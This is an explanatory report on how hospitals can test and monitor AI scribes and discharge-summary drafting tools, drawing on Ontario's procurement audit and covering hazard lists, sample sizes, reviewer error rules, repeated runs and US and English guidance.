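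The evaluators found the errors, but accuracy counted for too little in the scoring to keep those products out. Ontario's procurement minister, Stephen Crawford, replied that practitioners will always review the notes before making a decision, according to 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026). But Ontario didn't require the software to make doctors confirm that they had reviewed the notes.

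Another reply is that the products were old. Will Falk, the consultant who criticised the audit, calls them "2024-era scribes", and participants at the C.D. Howe meeting said the findings apply to tools in use through summer 2025. The products' age is a good reason not to treat the counts as today's error rates, and two recordings would be too few to estimate those rates anyway. It doesn't justify how Supply Ontario tested the products, and a buyer would still have to test the newer versions to know whether they are better.

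Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two Ontario family doctors who use AI scribes and research health technology, argue in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* that Supply Ontario relied too heavily on what suppliers said about themselves. They think this was a bigger problem than the fabrications that made headlines, and they call for independent verification. Supply Ontario has agreed to set minimum scores in future AI purchases and to consider live demonstrations, but it rejected the auditor's recommendation to give accuracy, security and bias more weight.

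### Define the use and list the hazards

A hospital should start its test by writing down what the model will do, for example draft discharge summaries for adult medical patients, and who will edit and sign the drafts. The hospital should also list the uses it is ruling out, such as suggesting diagnoses or any use on children's wards.

The people who write and receive the summaries can then list the hazards, meaning the ways the tool could contribute to harm. Each hazard needs a safeguard and a test.

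| Hazard | Possible cause | Safeguard | Charts to include in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The family doctor restarts a stopped tablet | The software doesn't send the model the relevant note | Send every progress note | Stays in which the team stopped a drug |
| The patient gets a drug they are allergic to | The model copies an outdated list | The doctor confirms allergies before signing | Charts with conflicting allergy lists |
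| The patient waits for an appointment that nobody booked | The model records a suggestion as a booking | The doctor checks the booking system | Stays in which doctors discussed follow-up but didn't arrange it |

### Choose the records

A purely random sample contains few unusual patients. If 10% of patients need an interpreter, a random sample of 300 charts will include only about 30 of them. The hospital can instead divide its recent charts into groups by specialty, language and length, then choose charts at random within each group.

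Suppose a hospital where 10% of patients need an interpreter tests 150 charts from those patients and 150 from the rest, and finds major errors in 9% and 3% of the drafts. Weighted by each group's share of patients, the overall rate is 0.1 × 9% + 0.9 × 3%, or 3.6%, rather than the simple average of 6%. The hospital should also report the separate rates, because the overall rate doesn't show that major errors were three times as common for patients who needed an interpreter.

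A test of a scribe should include the accents, face masks, interpreters and talkative relatives that staff encounter. Supply Ontario asked suppliers to describe how they controlled bias but didn't ask for test results.

The test charts should keep their copied paragraphs and outdated medication lists, because the charts in real use will contain them too. Staff also need one set of charts for improving the prompt and another for the final test. Otherwise the prompt may work well only on the charts they used to write it.

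### Fix the system and the rules

Before the final test, the hospital should freeze the model version, prompt, settings and the way the software selects documents. If someone improves the prompt halfway through, the earlier results no longer count towards the total.

The hospital should write down its error rules before anyone sees the results, since the reviewers' instructions alone moved one audit's rate from 28% to 97%. They should define a major error and specify whether a fact in the wrong section counts as an omission and whether the model may infer a diagnosis from a drug. The hospital should also decide in advance what result would stop the project, because staff who have spent months preparing for the tool may otherwise be tempted to reclassify a borderline error as minor.

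Two clinicians should then review each draft separately, with the full chart beside them, and a third should settle disagreements. The reviewers should also check doctors' summaries of the same stays under the same rules, without knowing which summaries the model wrote, though they may still recognise its style. The rules also need a separate category for statements that are missing from the chart but may be true, such as something the doctor learned at the bedside.

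Having two reviewers also helps the hospital estimate how many errors both of them missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 30 major errors and the other finds 24, including 18 of the same ones:

1. The second reviewer found 18 of the first reviewer's 30 errors, or 60%.
2. If the second reviewer finds 60% of all errors, then the 24 they found are 60% of the total, which must be 40.
3. Together the reviewers found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different errors, so they missed about four.

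The true number of errors is probably higher, because an error that is hard for one reviewer to find tends to be hard for the other. The hospital can check this by planting known errors in a few drafts. An LLM judge can suggest further errors to consider, but it misses too many omissions to replace the reviewers.

### How many notes are enough?

Suppose the reviewers find no major errors at all. The true rate could still be above zero, because the sample may have missed the faulty notes by chance. If a share p of all notes contain a major error, the chance that n independent notes contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

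(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n when n is large.

To show that fewer than 1 note in 1,000 has a major error, a hospital needs to review about 3,000 notes without finding one. If reviewers recognise only half of the faulty notes, they will see errors at half the true rate, so the hospital needs to review about 6,000 notes without finding a major error.

| Notes in which reviewers found no major error | Upper bound if they miss nothing | Upper bound if they miss half |
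|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | No useful limit |
| 30 | 9.5% | 19% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 0.1% |

The first row shows the sample size in Ontario's test, which was two notes. Even if both had been perfect, the test wouldn't have ruled out a product that makes major errors in three-quarters of its notes.

If a hospital finds one major error, it needs to test about 4,700 notes instead of 3,000. A hospital that tests unedited drafts will probably find more than one, as the physicians in the Davis pilot did. If it finds major errors in 15 of 300 drafts, the estimated rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 8%. That is precise enough to show that the drafts aren't safe to use unedited, but not to compare two products with similar rates.

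These calculations assume that each note is independent. In reality, one doctor's notes resemble each other because the doctor speaks, examines patients and edits in much the same way each time. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample size by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of notes per doctor and ρ (rho) measures how strongly errors cluster by doctor, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all of a doctor's notes have an error or none do). With 20 notes per doctor and a ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. The hospital would need 5,850 clean notes instead of 3,000, or 11,700 if reviewers find only half the errors. With five notes per doctor, the design effect is 1.2 and the hospital would need 3,600 notes, but from 720 doctors.

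A smaller hospital can't solve this by collecting more notes from the same doctors. If the correlation between notes by the same doctor is 0.05, even an unlimited number of notes from 40 doctors gives no more information than 800 independent notes (40 ÷ 0.05). Correcting for this correlation matters most when the hospital wants the result to hold for other doctors, such as next year's recruits, and less when all 40 doctors are in the sample and the claim is only about them.

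If two reviewers each spend 10 minutes on every note, reviewing 3,000 notes would take a combined 1,000 hours. Reviewing 5,850 would take 1,950 hours, about a year's full-time work for one person.

### Run each case more than once

A model that summarises a chart correctly once may leave out an allergy the next time, so one good summary is weak evidence that later ones will be good.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, measured this kind of inconsistency in 18 off-the-shelf models from leading suppliers. They used 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the researchers asked each model every question several times.

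The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, their scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%.

The drop for clinical notes could be much smaller or larger, because Kelly and colleagues built their questions from ones that at least one model had already got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. The method is still useful for a hospital, because an average from one try per question can hide two different problems.

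Suppose two tools each make a major error in 2% of drafts, and the hospital tests both on 500 charts. With one draft per chart, each tool would fail on about 10 charts. With four drafts per chart, the difference appears:

- **The first tool** fails on the same 10 charts every time. Staff can look for what those charts have in common, then change the prompt or exclude that kind of patient.
- **The second tool** fails at random, so about 39 charts have at least one faulty draft. No group of patients is safe from the error, and the hospital has to rely on review or choose another tool.

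The hospital can also reorder the notes, or make other small changes that shouldn't affect the summary's content, and check whether the content stays the same. But four drafts from each of 750 charts provide less evidence than 3,000 independent notes, because drafts from the same chart tend to contain the same mistakes.

### From silent running to full use

Testing a model on old charts can make it look better than it is, because those charts include notes that staff finished after the patient went home. A silent run, in which the model drafts summaries for current patients but no clinician sees them, lets reviewers check whether a late blood result or an unsigned note reaches the model in time. In a silent run of an AI scribe, doctors still write their own notes under ordinary conditions, so the hospital can compare the scribe's drafts with them. The scribe still records patients, so the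 usual consent rules apply.

A silent run can't show how well doctors correct the drafts. The hospital can measure this by letting one ward use the tool and comparing the source records, draft and signed version for a random sample of summaries. If the signed summaries contain more major errors than those the ward writes without the tool, the hospital should stop. If they don't, it can add wards one at a time. The first users are often volunteers who like new technology, so the results may change when everyone else joins.

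Staff also need a way to turn the tool off. ONC's *Organizational Responsibilities* (2025), part of the US government's SAFER checklists for using electronic records safely, recommends giving everyone in the IT department written instructions and the authority to disable an AI system at any hour. Organisations should also plan how to work without it, and clinicians should sign a form confirming they understand the risks before they get access.

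### Monitoring and retesting

After release, reviewers can check a random sample of drafts every month. Suppose 5% of drafts normally contain a major error, and reviewers check 100 drafts a month and investigate if 10 or more contain one. If the error rate stays at 5%, this rule would cause a false alarm in about 3% of months. If the rate doubles to 10%, the hospital has a 55% chance of noticing in the first month and an 80% chance of noticing within two.

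Such a sample is almost useless for finding rare errors. A mistake that affects 1 draft in 1,000 would appear in it about once every ten months, so the hospital also needs reports from staff and patients. The incident form should have a category for AI; the US veterans' system lacked one.

The hospital should retest the system after any change, including a new model version, prompt or note template, or the addition of a specialty. For a small change, staff can run the old and new versions on the same charts. If each version makes a major error on 15 of 300 charts, but only five of those charts are the same, the error rate hasn't changed. But the new version makes major errors on ten charts where the old one made none, and doctors may not know to look for them.

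The retest should include some new charts, because staff who keep adjusting a prompt to pass the same 300 will eventually get a score that overstates the model's accuracy. Running the same few charts every week could also show whether the drafts suddenly change after the supplier alters something without notice.

### Guidance in the US and England

*The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, from the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, is the best-known US guidance for hospitals. The Joint Commission accredits hospitals, and the coalition brings together health systems, technology companies and patient groups. In England, the standard DCB0129 applies to the makers of health software, and DCB0160 to the organisations that use it.

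| | Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | SAFER guide | DCB0129 and DCB0160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary | Self-assessment | Mandatory in England |
| Before use | Ask how the supplier tested the tool, and check it on local data | Test on local data, and conduct or wait for published clinical evaluations | The maker and the user each assess the clinical risks |
| During use | Monitor according to risk, with extra checks after some updates | Retest periodically and review a log of the tool's use | Keep the risk assessment up to date |
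| Main records | Policies, and reports to the hospital's board | A list of AI systems with their versions, and a log of inputs and outputs | A hazard log and a safety case |

None of the guidance sets a minimum sample size or a maximum error rate, so two hospitals could follow the same guidance and run tests of very different quality.

The Joint Commission and its partner tell hospitals to begin by asking how close a tool is to decisions about patients and what could go wrong if it performs poorly. This is a sensible way to decide how often to check it. But they also say that hospitals can check tools that "simply help with administrative or documentation tasks" only periodically. A discharge summary is documentation, yet the pneumonia patient's family doctor will use it to decide what to prescribe. A hospital that goes by the word "documentation" might hardly check the tool that writes these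 summaries, even though the opening questions would lead it to monitor the tool closely.

In 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification based on this work, and the coalition published more detailed playbooks, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman explains that the programme assesses an organisation's governance and doesn't certify individual AI products. A certificate is therefore weak evidence that a particular AI scribe writes accurate notes.

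The SAFER guide is more specific about record-keeping. It recommends logging the AI version, the time, the patient, the responsible clinician, the input and the output, which is much of what an investigator would need after an error.

The English standards come closest to assurance in the full sense, because a safety case sets out the argument and the evidence in writing. According to NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, the hazard log must track each hazard from detection through risk evaluation and mitigation to monitoring. The maker and the hospital must both assess the risks, so a hospital can't rely entirely on the supplier's work, whereas Supply Ontario largely did.

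The current versions of both standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, date from 2018. Patient Safety Learning's *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap* (2025) argues that they were designed for predictable software with fixed logic and assume systems behave consistently. A hospital can still use a hazard log for a language model, but it has to record how often an error occurs instead of marking the hazard as fixed after one successful test. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* gives AI that supports clinical decisions as one reason for revising the standards. The consultation closed on September 11, 2026.

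### Should every site do its own testing?

The reason to test at every site is that results from one hospital may not hold at another. Hospitals have different templates, patients and record systems, and many write their own prompts. In the audit of three commercial scribes, the products did much worse on British recordings than on American ones.

But few clinics could do the work described here. Three doctors who share a practice can't spend 1,000 hours reviewing notes, and their notes would be too similar to support a claim about rare errors. In the SAFER guide's list of whom to consult about AI, the entry for small organisations is "Wait for better evidence". This advice is cautious, but clinics that follow it go without a tool that might help them, and some of their doctors may start using one unofficially. Falk warns that the alternative to formal governance is "unmanaged grey usage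 with consumer tools".

Canada has tried sharing the work of testing. Canada Health Infoway, a federally funded organisation, offered up to 10,000 primary care clinicians a one-year licence for an AI scribe from a list of approved suppliers. According to the C.D. Howe Institute, a national advisory group set the requirements and took part in testing and live demonstrations so that provinces wouldn't each have to repeat the evaluation. About 90% of clinicians later rated the scribes as valuable to their practice, but this doesn't show whether the notes were accurate.

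Shared monitoring could produce much better evidence about rare errors than monitoring at any single clinic. The Canadian programme covers about 1.2 million patient encounters a month. Checking one note in every 1,000 would give 1,200 reviewed notes a month, or 3,600 after three months. Those notes would come from thousands of clinicians, so clustering would matter very little. Clinics could protect patients' privacy by reviewing their own notes and sharing only the counts, but they would all need to use the same rules for identifying errors.

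A poor shared test affects everyone who relies on it. Ontario told doctors that the approved AI scribes met provincial requirements for clinical functions, privacy and data storage, so a doctor had little reason to suspect that accuracy had counted for 4% of the score. A shared tester should publish its methods, its error counts and the exact versions it tested.

Even with a good shared test, each clinic should run a small test of its own. One reviewer would need about five hours to check 30 notes. If a local template or microphone causes a major error in 10% of notes, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one such error. A large hospital that writes its own prompts needs to do much more testing, because the shared results don't apply to a configuration nobody else has tested.
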